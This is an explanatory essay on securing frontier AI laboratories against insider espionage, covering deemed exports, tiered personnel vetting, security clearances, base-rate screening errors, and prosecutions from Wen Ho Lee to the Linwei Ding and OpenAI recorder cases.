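Defence contractors, chip firms and universities have dealt with deemed exports for decades. They manage them with technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may see what, and under which conditions. Just Security lists the elements the Commerce Department looks for: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. In practice, the company restricts access to the work that needs a licence, and the rest of its staff work as usual.

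In their July 2026 Just Security article, Khawam and Schnabel say they want every frontier laboratory with foreign staff who might reach controlled information to have such a plan. They point out that an aerospace company can log who opened which drawing, but an internal AI model can produce controlled information on request, including information that nobody had stored. They therefore recommend logging what employees ask these models and what the models answer. For an engineer who works with a model all day, that log would be close to a record of his working thoughts. A laboratory could reduce the intrusion by logging only the models that can produce controlled information and by restricting who may read the logs.

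Even with a plan, the company must apply for a licence for each employee who needs one. Officials assess the employee's résumé for the risk of diversion, and the employee has to stay away from the work until they decide. Exceptions let companies release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Weapons-related information falls under a separate, stricter set of rules called ITAR, and the policy there is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that laboratories may have to keep some employees out of tests that try to draw weapons information from a model, which is much narrower than keeping them away from all models.

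### Checks that depend on access

The same article proposes three levels of vetting:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, would go through a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and accept continuous checks afterwards.

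Like the SL5 standard's vetting levels, these are based on the harm a person in a given job could do. This is a better basis than nationality, because a foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an American engineer too.

The review of foreign contacts borrows from an ITAR provision under which nationality alone does not bar somebody from access. Reviewers look instead for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their nationals, or business and financial ties. A researcher from Shanghai who phones her parents every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Unless reviewers use judgement, a contacts test could therefore exclude most of the people a nationality test would, after a more intrusive investigation. It would also catch an American-born engineer with an undisclosed business in Shenzhen, whom a nationality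 test would miss.

### What a full clearance asks

For the top level, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting SEAD-4, the US government's guidelines for deciding on personnel clearances, which let people see classified information. The clearance process is the most demanding form of vetting that large numbers of Americans go through.

Applicants fill in a long questionnaire that asks for ten years of addresses and jobs, relatives and their citizenship, close foreign contacts and foreign travel. It also covers debts, arrests, drug use and some kinds of mental health treatment. Investigators check the answers against records and, for higher clearances, interview colleagues and neighbours. An official then weighs the results under thirteen headings, including allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, finances, sexual behaviour, alcohol and the handling of protected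 information. The government keeps checking criminal and financial records for as long as the clearance lasts. Kerr-McGee's questions about union membership and affairs were cruder, but they overlap with the clearance inquiry.

Only US citizens can normally hold a clearance, which excludes permanent residents even though the deemed-export rule does not apply to them. Agencies may grant a non-citizen with rare skills limited access to some classified information, but they seldom do. Federal law also bars current users of illegal drugs from holding a clearance. This can include people whose cannabis use is permitted by California.

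The government must normally give written reasons for refusing a security clearance, and the applicant can reply and appeal within the executive branch. Courts rarely review the substance of a refusal, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the judgement belongs to the executive.

Security clearances are for access to classified information, and commercial model weights are not classified, so a laboratory cannot simply ask the government to clear the people who guard them. Classifying the weights would be harsher on staff than the June order was, because every non-citizen, including permanent residents, would lose access, and the restriction would not end after 18 days.

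### The government's offer to help with vetting

One week before the Commerce Department's letter, President Trump had offered the laboratories more useful help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships within 120 days with willing companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. This help could include personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence, joint testing of AI systems by simulated attackers, and better protection for data centres.

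The period ended on 3 October 2026. It is unclear what the agencies have done about vetting, and the President did not ask for a public report. They could have met the deadline without vetting anybody, because he wrote only that the partnerships "may include" it. The commitments that Anthropic published after the export order do not mention vetting.

Slow background checks may be less of an obstacle than they used to be. An official of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most US background checks, said in June that AI is cutting them from months to hours (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The agency wants AI to make many tiny decisions and pass the result up to a human. Faster checks would help foreign researchers who are waiting to start work, and would also remove one practical limit on how many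 people an employer can investigate.

Companies have a legal reason to want the state's help with vetting. Most frontier laboratories are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background checks that an employer buys from an outside investigator. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because companies do not want to give a suspected spy a copy of the report.

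Khawam and Schnabel suggest two ways around this. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation, or Congress could override the California procedures for a defined set of AI jobs. Either would make counter-intelligence checks easier. But the California rules also protect honest employees, who can't correct a mistake in a report they never see. Klaus Traube, a reactor manager bugged by West German intelligence, couldn't see the files until a magazine obtained them. An informal recommendation might leave an employee worse off than a denied clearance, which comes with reasons and an appeal. If the government starts advising laboratories on whom to trust, it should probably give employees reasons and an appeal too.

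### Why most of the people a check flags are innocent

Screening errors matter so much here because spies are rare. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 staff, five of whom spy for a foreign service, and uses a check that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the check is probably more accurate than any real one.

The check flags four of the five spies and 5 percent of the other 4,995 people, which is about 250. Only about one in 64 of the 254 suspects is a spy. The fifth spy has passed and may enjoy more trust than before. If the laboratory dismissed every suspect, it would lose a twentieth of its workforce without removing the fifth spy.

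In 2003, the US National Research Council did a similar calculation for lie detector tests. In its example, ten spies work among 10,000 employees. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

If a second check on the 254 were as accurate as the first, and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would leave about 16 people flagged, roughly three of them spies. But two checks that both treat relatives in China as a warning sign will mostly flag the same innocent people.

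The laboratory could also check fewer people. Suppose 1,500 of the staff are foreign nationals and four of the five spies are among them, an assumption that favours screening by nationality. Suppose too that 200 people have the most sensitive access, and that two of the spies have joined this group because a foreign service would want them there.

| Who the laboratory checks | Innocent people flagged | Spies flagged, on average | Spies among those flagged |
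|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 250 | 4.0 | 1 in 64 |
| The 1,500 foreign nationals | 75 | 3.2 | 1 in 24 |
| The 200 with the most sensitive access | 10 | 1.6 | 1 in 7 |

On these assumptions, nationality does carry some information, but choosing whom to check by their access gives a far better list with much less intrusion. It leaves three spies unexamined, who can't reach the weights but can still take ideas.

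Excluding all foreign nationals, as the June order briefly did, does much worse than any check. It would exclude 1,496 innocent people to remove four spies, or 374 per spy. The spy with an American passport would stay, and the foreign intelligence service would recruit its next agents from among citizens.

How the laboratory responds to a flag matters as much as how it produces one. If every flag leads to dismissal, 250 innocent people lose their jobs. Talking to the flagged person, or requiring a colleague's approval for their sensitive operations, does much less harm, so the laboratory can accept a less accurate check.

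### The researchers a laboratory could lose

Many leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a talent tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

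These figures overstate how many people an order like the one in June would shut out, because someone born abroad may now be a citizen or permanent resident, and someone educated abroad may always have been American. The laboratories do not publish how many foreign persons they employ. Still, the figures give an idea of how many people might take a nationality rule as a sign that they are unwelcome, whether or not it applied to them.

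Excluding a researcher can also give an adversary the expertise that the exclusion was meant to protect. Qian Xuesen was a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked on American military rockets. In 1950 the US government withdrew his clearance over alleged communist ties, then kept him in the country for five years under close restrictions. He left for China in 1955 and went on to lead its missile programme. One case doesn't show that excluded researchers usually help a rival, and Qian was exceptionally able. But an AI researcher who leaves also takes years of knowledge, which limits on network bandwidth can't prevent.

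China apparently worries about the same kind of loss. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. In March, The Information reported that the parent company of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, was holding some staff members' passports. Such controls may keep some knowledge in China, but they also give talented researchers a reason to work elsewhere. The United States benefits from that only while its own laboratories look more attractive.

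### Company counter-intelligence

The government's plans for vetting remain vague, but the laboratories have been hiring their own counter-intelligence staff. In November 2026 Reuters compiled figures from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, which the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala relayed in *एआई कंपनियों में जासूसों की बढ़ी मांग* (2026). Anthropic had hired 33 such staff so far that year, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine. One of its engineers had recently been arrested on suspicion of hiding a listening device in a conference room. The chip company Nvidia had hired 16. Salaries ranged from $200,000 to $500,000 a year, and a former Secret Service agent said there were not enough experienced people to meet demand.

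These numbers are small for companies of this size, and the companies have been growing quickly, so the increase does not necessarily mean that they watch each employee more closely. Some of the work may not involve watching employees at all. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI officer, said an approach typically begins at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. The early signs include persistent questions about sensitive matters, a wish to meet influential colleagues, and pressure to keep the conversation secret. An employer can train all its staff to recognise and report these signs without investigating anybody's family, so training is one of the least intrusive measures available. It also suits secrets that people carry in their heads.

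The harder part is handling reports about employees. A company's security team answers to its managers, whereas a state intelligence service answers, at least on paper, to courts and legislators. An employee the team suspects may learn nothing until he loses his access or his job.

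## Espionage prosecutions of scientists from Wen Ho Lee to the AI laboratories

A company can dismiss an employee it suspects of spying without proving anything, but a prosecutor has to name an offence and persuade a jury and a judge, either of whom can reject the case. Trials therefore give the public its best evidence of how often official suspicions about scientists turn out to be right. In the United States, prosecutors have convicted real thieves, but they have also jailed or bankrupted scientists over suspicions they could not prove.

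### Wen Ho Lee and the W-88 warhead

In 1995 intelligence analysts at the US Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, began to suspect that China had obtained design details of the W-88, a compact warhead carried on Trident submarine missiles. Their evidence included a document that a Chinese official gave the CIA that year. The agency later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him.

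In 1996 the department's investigators named Wen Ho Lee and his wife Sylvia, who both worked at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, as suspects in the leak. Lee, a US citizen born in Taiwan, wrote computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. He had access to information about the W-88 and had travelled to China. In 1982 he had also telephoned a scientist suspected of spying for China and offered to find out who had informed on him. These were fair reasons to investigate Lee, but none showed that he had given anyone a secret.

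Attorney General Janet Reno later asked a federal prosecutor, Randy Bellows, to review the investigation. His report, which the Justice Department partly released in 2001, found that the inquiry had badly misstated the evidence. The analysts had never established that the leak came from Los Alamos, and hundreds of people elsewhere in the government and at defence contractors had access to the same information. The FBI still investigated the Lees for about three years without testing that premise.

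Bellows quoted an early plan for the inquiry that proposed starting with US citizens of Chinese heritage, but he concluded that race was not why investigators had chosen Lee. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counter-intelligence at Los Alamos, disagreed. He said in a sworn statement that ethnicity had been crucial, and that white colleagues with similar access and travel had not attracted the same attention. Bellows also criticised the FBI for doing too little to investigate Lee, since agents could have searched his computer years earlier.

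The New York Times reported the suspected theft in March 1999. FBI agents questioned Lee the next day and reminded him that the Rosenbergs, a couple convicted of passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, had been executed. The Energy Department dismissed him a day later. Investigators then searched his computer and found that he had copied a large collection of weapons codes from the secure network to an open one, then to portable tapes. Seven tapes were missing. Lee said he had made them as backups and thrown them away. Copying the files was a serious breach but had no known connection to the W-88.

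On 10 December 1999 a grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets. Thirty-nine of them carried a possible life sentence, because they accused him of intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country. No count accused him of passing anything to anyone. Government experts told the court that the missing tapes could upset the global balance of power, and the judge refused bail. Lee spent 278 days in jail, nearly all of them in solitary confinement. He exercised for an hour a day in shackles and saw his family for an hour a week.

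The case against Lee collapsed in August 2000. The FBI's main witness, Robert Messemer, admitted that he had wrongly accused Lee of deceiving a colleague to use his computer. John Richter, a veteran weapons designer, testified that about 99 percent of the information was already public. Judge James Parker ordered Lee's release on bail, but an appeals court blocked it. Parker also told prosecutors to hand over documents that might show whether they had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity. He ruled that the defence could use some of the classified material at trial, which would have forced the government to reveal secrets in open court or drop charges.

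Lee pleaded guilty on 13 September 2000 to one count of unlawfully keeping national defence information, and Parker sentenced him to time served. The judge apologised for the way the executive branch had held Lee and said that the senior officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation and each of us who is a citizen of it". Reno declined to apologise and defended the plea agreement as the best way to find out what had happened to the tapes. In 2006 Lee settled a lawsuit over leaks to the press for about $1.6 million. The government paid $895,000, and five news organisations paid the rest.

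Prosecuting Wen Ho Lee did little to improve security. Nobody recovered the missing tapes, and the government has never publicly established how China learned about the W-88 warhead. A network that stopped users from copying classified files to an open machine would have prevented the breach without anyone having to study Lee's travel or telephone calls.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against trade-secret theft, hacking and covert influence on behalf of the Chinese state. He also told prosecutors to pursue "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in universities and laboratories whom China might use to gather technology.

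The department never published a definition of a China Initiative case or a full count. In December 2021 the magazine MIT Technology Review reconstructed the list from press releases and court records. It found:

- 77 cases, in which about a quarter of the defendants had so far pleaded guilty or lost at trial;
- 19 cases with a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets;
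- 23 cases about research integrity, mostly scientists who had allegedly hidden Chinese posts or funding;
- 148 individual defendants, 130 of them (88 percent) of Chinese heritage.

After the magazine asked about the cases, the department deleted some of them from its website.

The low conviction rate partly reflects the many defendants who were in China, out of reach of American courts. The 88 percent is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a programme about China will mostly lead to people with ties to China. Comparing how often cases against different groups fail is a better test. If prosecutors demand the same evidence against everyone, the failure rates should be similar. Andrew Chongseh Kim, a legal scholar, applied this test to 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, before the initiative began. He found that 21 percent of the defendants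 of Chinese descent were never proven guilty of a serious crime, compared with 11 percent of those who were not Asian. He inferred ethnicity from names, and chance could explain some of the gap in a sample this small, but the result suggests that prosecutors accepted weaker evidence against people with Chinese names.

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology professor at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go to trial under the China Initiative. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA, which by law may not fund work with Chinese institutions. An FBI agent admitted at the trial that he had used false information to put Hu on a no-fly list. The jury deadlocked, with two jurors unconvinced that Hu had done anything wrong, according to the American Institute of Physics. Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him in September 2021, finding no evidence that Hu had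 meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. By then Hu had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest.

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with concealing Chinese ties in a grant application to the Energy Department. They dropped the case a year later, before trial, after department officials told them that the application had not required him to disclose those ties. According to his lawyers at Steptoe, Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician in Illinois, was also cleared of every grant-fraud charge, but his convictions for failing to report a foreign bank account stood.

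The Justice Department argued that this kind of concealment was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even where no theft or espionage took place. It also had some strong cases. A jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. Another jury convicted Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at GE Power, of conspiring to commit economic espionage. Zheng argued on appeal that he had meant to benefit only himself, but the court found enough evidence that he had meant to benefit China, according to Midpage's summary of *United States v. Zheng*.

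The department did worse against Chinese state-backed companies. Sessions launched the initiative alongside charges against the chip maker Fujian Jinhua, which a judge acquitted in 2024. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that in July 2026 the department dropped its prosecution of Pangang, a state-owned group accused of economic espionage, and agreed never to bring the charges again. A company in China can fight a case from a distance, while a professor in Tennessee loses his salary the day he is arrested.

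Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division under President Biden, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said he had seen no sign of bias in the decisions to prosecute, but he thought that grouping cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China. He replaced the programme with a strategy that also covered Russia and Iran, and gave his division a larger role in supervising cases against academics.

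Republicans in Congress have tried to bring back the China Initiative. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar programme aimed at the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not take it up. House appropriators pressed for a revival again in 2025.

### How scientists responded

Outside the courts, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, ran its own inquiries into scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. The journal Science reported in 2023 that the agency had questioned universities about 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs. Very few faced criminal charges, so hardly any of the evidence came before a judge.

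In the summer of 2021, Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona worked with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, to survey 1,949 scientists at 83 American universities. About 51 percent of the scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear of surveillance by the US government, compared with 12 percent of the other scientists. This is the more useful of the two main surveys because it has a comparison group.

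Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and colleagues surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Forty-five percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more, which for many American scientists would mean a much smaller laboratory. People who felt strongly were probably more likely to respond, so these percentages may be too high.

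Not everyone who plans to leave does so, but Xie and colleagues also tracked actual departures using the addresses on scientists' published papers. They counted nearly 20,000 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021, and found that departures rose by about 75 percent after the initiative began. Some of these people would have left anyway, because China was offering better salaries and laboratories and the pandemic disrupted travel and work. The initiative probably explains part of the increase, but the data don't show how much.

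In a few years, the China Initiative led to the convictions of perhaps a few dozen people, some of whom had stolen nothing. If even one in twenty of the researchers who left the United States after 2018 did so because of the initiative, the country lost hundreds of researchers as a result.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The alleged theft by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was the kind of case the Justice Department wanted to focus on after the China Initiative ended, according to The Wire China. Ding came to the United States from China as a student in 2010 and joined Google in 2019, where he worked on the data centres that train AI models. From May 2022 he copied internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according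 to Courthouse News (*Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). The trade secrets among them concerned Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

While he was at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founded another, called Zhisuan. In a document he circulated in November 2023, he promised investors that the company could replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, so that he would seem to be at his desk.

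In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years per count instead of ten, and prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those seven counts because of a problem with the dates:

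| Period | What Ding did | Evidence that he meant to help the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded the documents to his own account | Too little for a reasonable jury, the judge found |
| September to December 2023 | Sought work with state bodies and applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai | Some |
| December 2023 | Downloaded the documents to his own laptop | Some, but prosecutors had not presented this step to the jury as a theft |

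Prosecutors replied that the uploads and the download were parts of one continuing scheme. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at trial. The judge also saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The acquittal is narrower than it sounds, since Ding did seek Chinese government support and his theft convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months, and ordered him to pay over $189,000. The sentence will seem light to anyone who thinks AI secrets are as valuable as officials say. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing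 his theft convictions.

The executive branch then turned to sanctions, which need no jury. On 19 October the State Department imposed them on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan early funding in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied that it had invested and said nobody had contacted it beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

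Many of the measures proposed for AI laboratories would have done little to stop Ding. He became a permanent resident in 2021, before the thefts began, so the deemed-export rule did not cover him. A limit on outgoing traffic would not have helped much either, because at three kilobytes a page, 14,000 pages of plain text would pass through even a 100-kilobit-per-second connection in about an hour. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have been a better defence, and it would have applied to every employee equally.

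### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

On 30 September, OpenAI security staff sweeping an executive conference room in San Francisco found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (US Department of Justice, 2026) summarises the complaint, according to which cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. Prosecutors say he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build and encrypt the device, and an internal tool to find out where executives met. They also say investigators found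 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings.

Prosecutors have emphasized his Saudi contacts. They say he exchanged messages with a member of the royal family who urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. They also told the court that a Saudi military official paid for the tickets on which his wife and baby left the day after his arrest. His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and point out that he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026).

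Neither the complaint nor the indictment of 27 October accuses him of espionage or of stealing trade secrets. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. In November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A prosecutor later said his computer contained trade-secret material. Both statements can be true, because an engineer can have such material without having stolen it, but neither establishes his motive.

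Officials had spoken less cautiously at the time of the arrest. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the case to "winning the global super intelligence race", and the FBI director, Kash Patel, described it as part of a top counter-intelligence priority. The judge, Alex Tse, at first refused bail because Alfozan might flee, but on 24 November he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse remarked that the case did not, at that point, involve a spy story, as reported in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence wants a delay.

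The government has reason to worry that suspects will flee. In 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics, and a second man accused in the case left the country before prosecutors could charge him. Even so, Alfozan got bail after less than seven weeks, while Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement.

If the allegations are true, ordinary security could have stopped most of the recording. A locked door would have kept an unauthorised engineer like Alfozan out of the room, and a restricted calendar would have hidden the executives' meetings from him. OpenAI says it had limited his access to parts of the office after finding the recorder. But he allegedly got back into the room on 5 October and looked behind the television, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026).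 A review of foreign contacts might also have flagged him, along with many innocent colleagues.

### Where the failed cases went wrong

Lee became a suspect before anyone had established the crime. His travel and contacts made him a plausible suspect, and the FBI then stopped asking who else might have leaked the information. At the time, Robert Hanssen, an American-born agent in the FBI's counter-intelligence division, had been selling secrets to Moscow for years. The FBI caught him five months after Lee's plea.

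Some defenders of the initiative would reply that China does target people of Chinese origin, and it does run programmes to recruit them. According to the US Department of Justice, an engineer named Gong, who received nearly four years in prison for stealing trade secrets, had applied to Chinese talent programmes and stressed the military uses of his work. But an investigator can act on such applications without treating ancestry as a reason for suspicion, because they would be just as relevant whatever the applicant's origin.

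The cases against Hu and Chen failed for a different reason. Prosecutors could not show espionage, so they charged the scientists with leaving something off a form. A careless professor may make the same omission as a spy, and agencies could have dealt with most omissions by asking for a correction or suspending a grant. Such charges still tempt prosecutors because they require no proof of a foreign state's involvement, and because a person who hides a foreign salary may well be hiding something worse.

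AI laboratories could easily repeat this mistake. Proposals for vetting staff in their most sensitive jobs include detailed questionnaires about foreign contacts and finances. If the government collects the answers, an omission could become a federal crime, since lying to a federal agency carries up to five years in prison. A researcher who forgot to list a conference in Shenzhen would then be easier to prosecute than a colleague who had copied files. Prosecutors could avoid this by bringing such charges only when the omission hid another crime.

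Most of the harm from secrecy in Lee's case came before trial. The judge refused bail partly because experts warned about classified codes, and the defence needed months to challenge those warnings. Much of the evidence in the two AI cases, such as upload logs, camera footage and audio files, is easier to test. Chhabria could compare the dates of Ding's uploads with those of his state contacts because both were in the trial record. Trade secrets need some protection in court, but a judge can seal a document without hiding the accusation from the defendant.

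### The Super Intelligence Task Force

Attorney General Todd Blanche put the Justice Department's AI work under a new Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated 13 October 2026, the day the department announced Alfozan's arrest. He made it public on 5 November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The task force absorbs an AI task force the department created in January, and its members include the FBI and the National Security Division, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

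The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force will coordinate criminal and civil cases, sort out overlapping investigations, recommend priorities and write guidance on prosecuting AI-related crimes. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists foreign states, criminal organisations, fraudsters and companies among its targets. Because the mandate does not name a country, it avoids the problem that Olsen cited in ending the China Initiative. Much will depend on which cases the task force prioritises.

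Central review could prevent some weak prosecutions. Lawyers who had seen several economic espionage trials might have noticed the gap in Ding's timeline before the case went to the jury. But prosecutors have to tell the task force about a new investigation, or a plan to bring charges or settle, only if it asks, and they can skip this in an emergency. The task force also has a stake in visible results. One of its leaders, Stephen Weiss, said that the department would use its legal tools as a deterrent, and deterrence works only if people hear about the cases.

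The task force's six listed functions do not include publishing the outcomes of its cases. MIT Technology Review had to piece together the China Initiative's record from old press releases, only a few months before the programme ended. An annual table of charges, convictions, dismissals and acquittals would let outsiders see a similar pattern much sooner, and would cost the department very little.

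## Private firms that hold state secrets

Prosecution usually comes after a secret has been lost. The US government also tries to prevent losses by requiring private companies that hold its secrets to accept its rules. Aircraft makers, software firms and universities have worked this way for decades while selling ordinary products or teaching students. If AI laboratories could do the same, they might protect the most dangerous parts of their work and otherwise remain normal companies.

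### How a company gets a facility clearance

President George H. W. Bush created the National Industrial Security Program in 1993 to replace a patchwork of rules from different agencies. Its rulebook is now Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises most of the companies. A company goes through roughly these steps:

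1. **Sponsorship.** A company cannot apply on its own behalf. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, has to state that it needs the company for classified work.
2. **Ownership review.** The company discloses its foreign shareholders, lenders, directors and income, including any foreign person who owns five percent or more of a class of its shares.
3. **Cleared managers.** The most senior manager, the security officer and the head of the insider-threat programme must be US citizens with personnel clearances as high as the company's own. The board can formally exclude other directors from classified information, and they then need no clearance.
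4. **Approved rooms and computers.** The facility clearance alone does not let a company keep secrets on its premises. Officials separately approve each storage area and each computer system that will handle them.
5. **Inspections.** DCSA reviews the company's security and rates it on a five-step scale from superior to unsatisfactory. The company also inspects itself every year and must report suspicious contacts and troubling facts about its cleared staff.

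A company with foreign owners may still qualify to hold state secrets. If a foreign shareholder has a small stake and cannot appoint a director, a board resolution may be enough. A foreign parent company may have to hand its voting rights to American citizens whom the government has approved. These rules would matter for AI laboratories, because Gulf sovereign wealth funds have invested in several of them.

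The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees about 10,000 companies with 12,500 cleared facilities, and about a million contractor employees hold personnel clearances. In 2024 and 2025, a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average. Clearing a company can take longer. Anthropic received its top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A laboratory that applied only once its models seemed dangerous would probably have developed several more by the time it was cleared.

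The government charges companies no fee for clearances and pays for the investigations, which cost a few hundred dollars for a secret clearance and more than $5,000 for a top-secret one. Companies pay for guards, secure rooms and separate computers, though they can usually recover much of this through the prices of their government contracts. The office that oversees classification estimated industry's total cost at around $1.2 billion a year in the early 2010s. That is modest for the whole defence industry, but it excludes the cost of delays caused by secrecy.

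### What keeps the secrecy within bounds

The programme limits secrecy mainly by attaching it to particular contracts. Each classified contract comes with a form that specifies which information is secret and at what level. The government decides this, but the company can challenge a classification it thinks is wrong. When the contract ends, the company has to return or destroy the classified material unless the government lets it keep some.

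Organizations can also confine secret work to particular places. Boeing builds fighters in closed areas and sells airliners worldwide. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, which does classified defence research, while students on the main campus take ordinary courses. Employees without a clearance may never notice the classified work.

A third limit is legal. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. A commercial model that a laboratory trained with its own money and data does not obviously qualify. Nuclear weapons information is an exception because the law treats it as secret no matter who creates it.

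These limits protect companies from the state, but they also leave much of what spies want outside the programme. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with hackers who stole data on military aircraft, including the C-17 transport plane, from Boeing and other contractors. In 2018 the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes of material on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor. The material was on an unclassified network, although officials considered it highly sensitive as a whole.

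The weights of a commercial AI model would be in the same position. A laboratory could earn the highest inspection rating for the room where twelve employees do classified work for the Pentagon, while a foreign intelligence service copied its best model from the open part of the company. Facility clearance is therefore much stronger evidence that companies can guard clearly marked-off secrets than that they can guard the main asset of their commercial business.

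### Edward Snowden at Booz Allen

In the programme's best-known failure, Edward Snowden took documents while working for contractors at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii, so his employers' own premises hardly mattered. He worked first for Dell and from the spring of 2013 for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. He had been at Booz Allen for less than three months when newspapers began to publish the documents. Congressional investigators later concluded that he had removed about 1.5 million documents, although no one has shown that he gave nearly that many to journalists.

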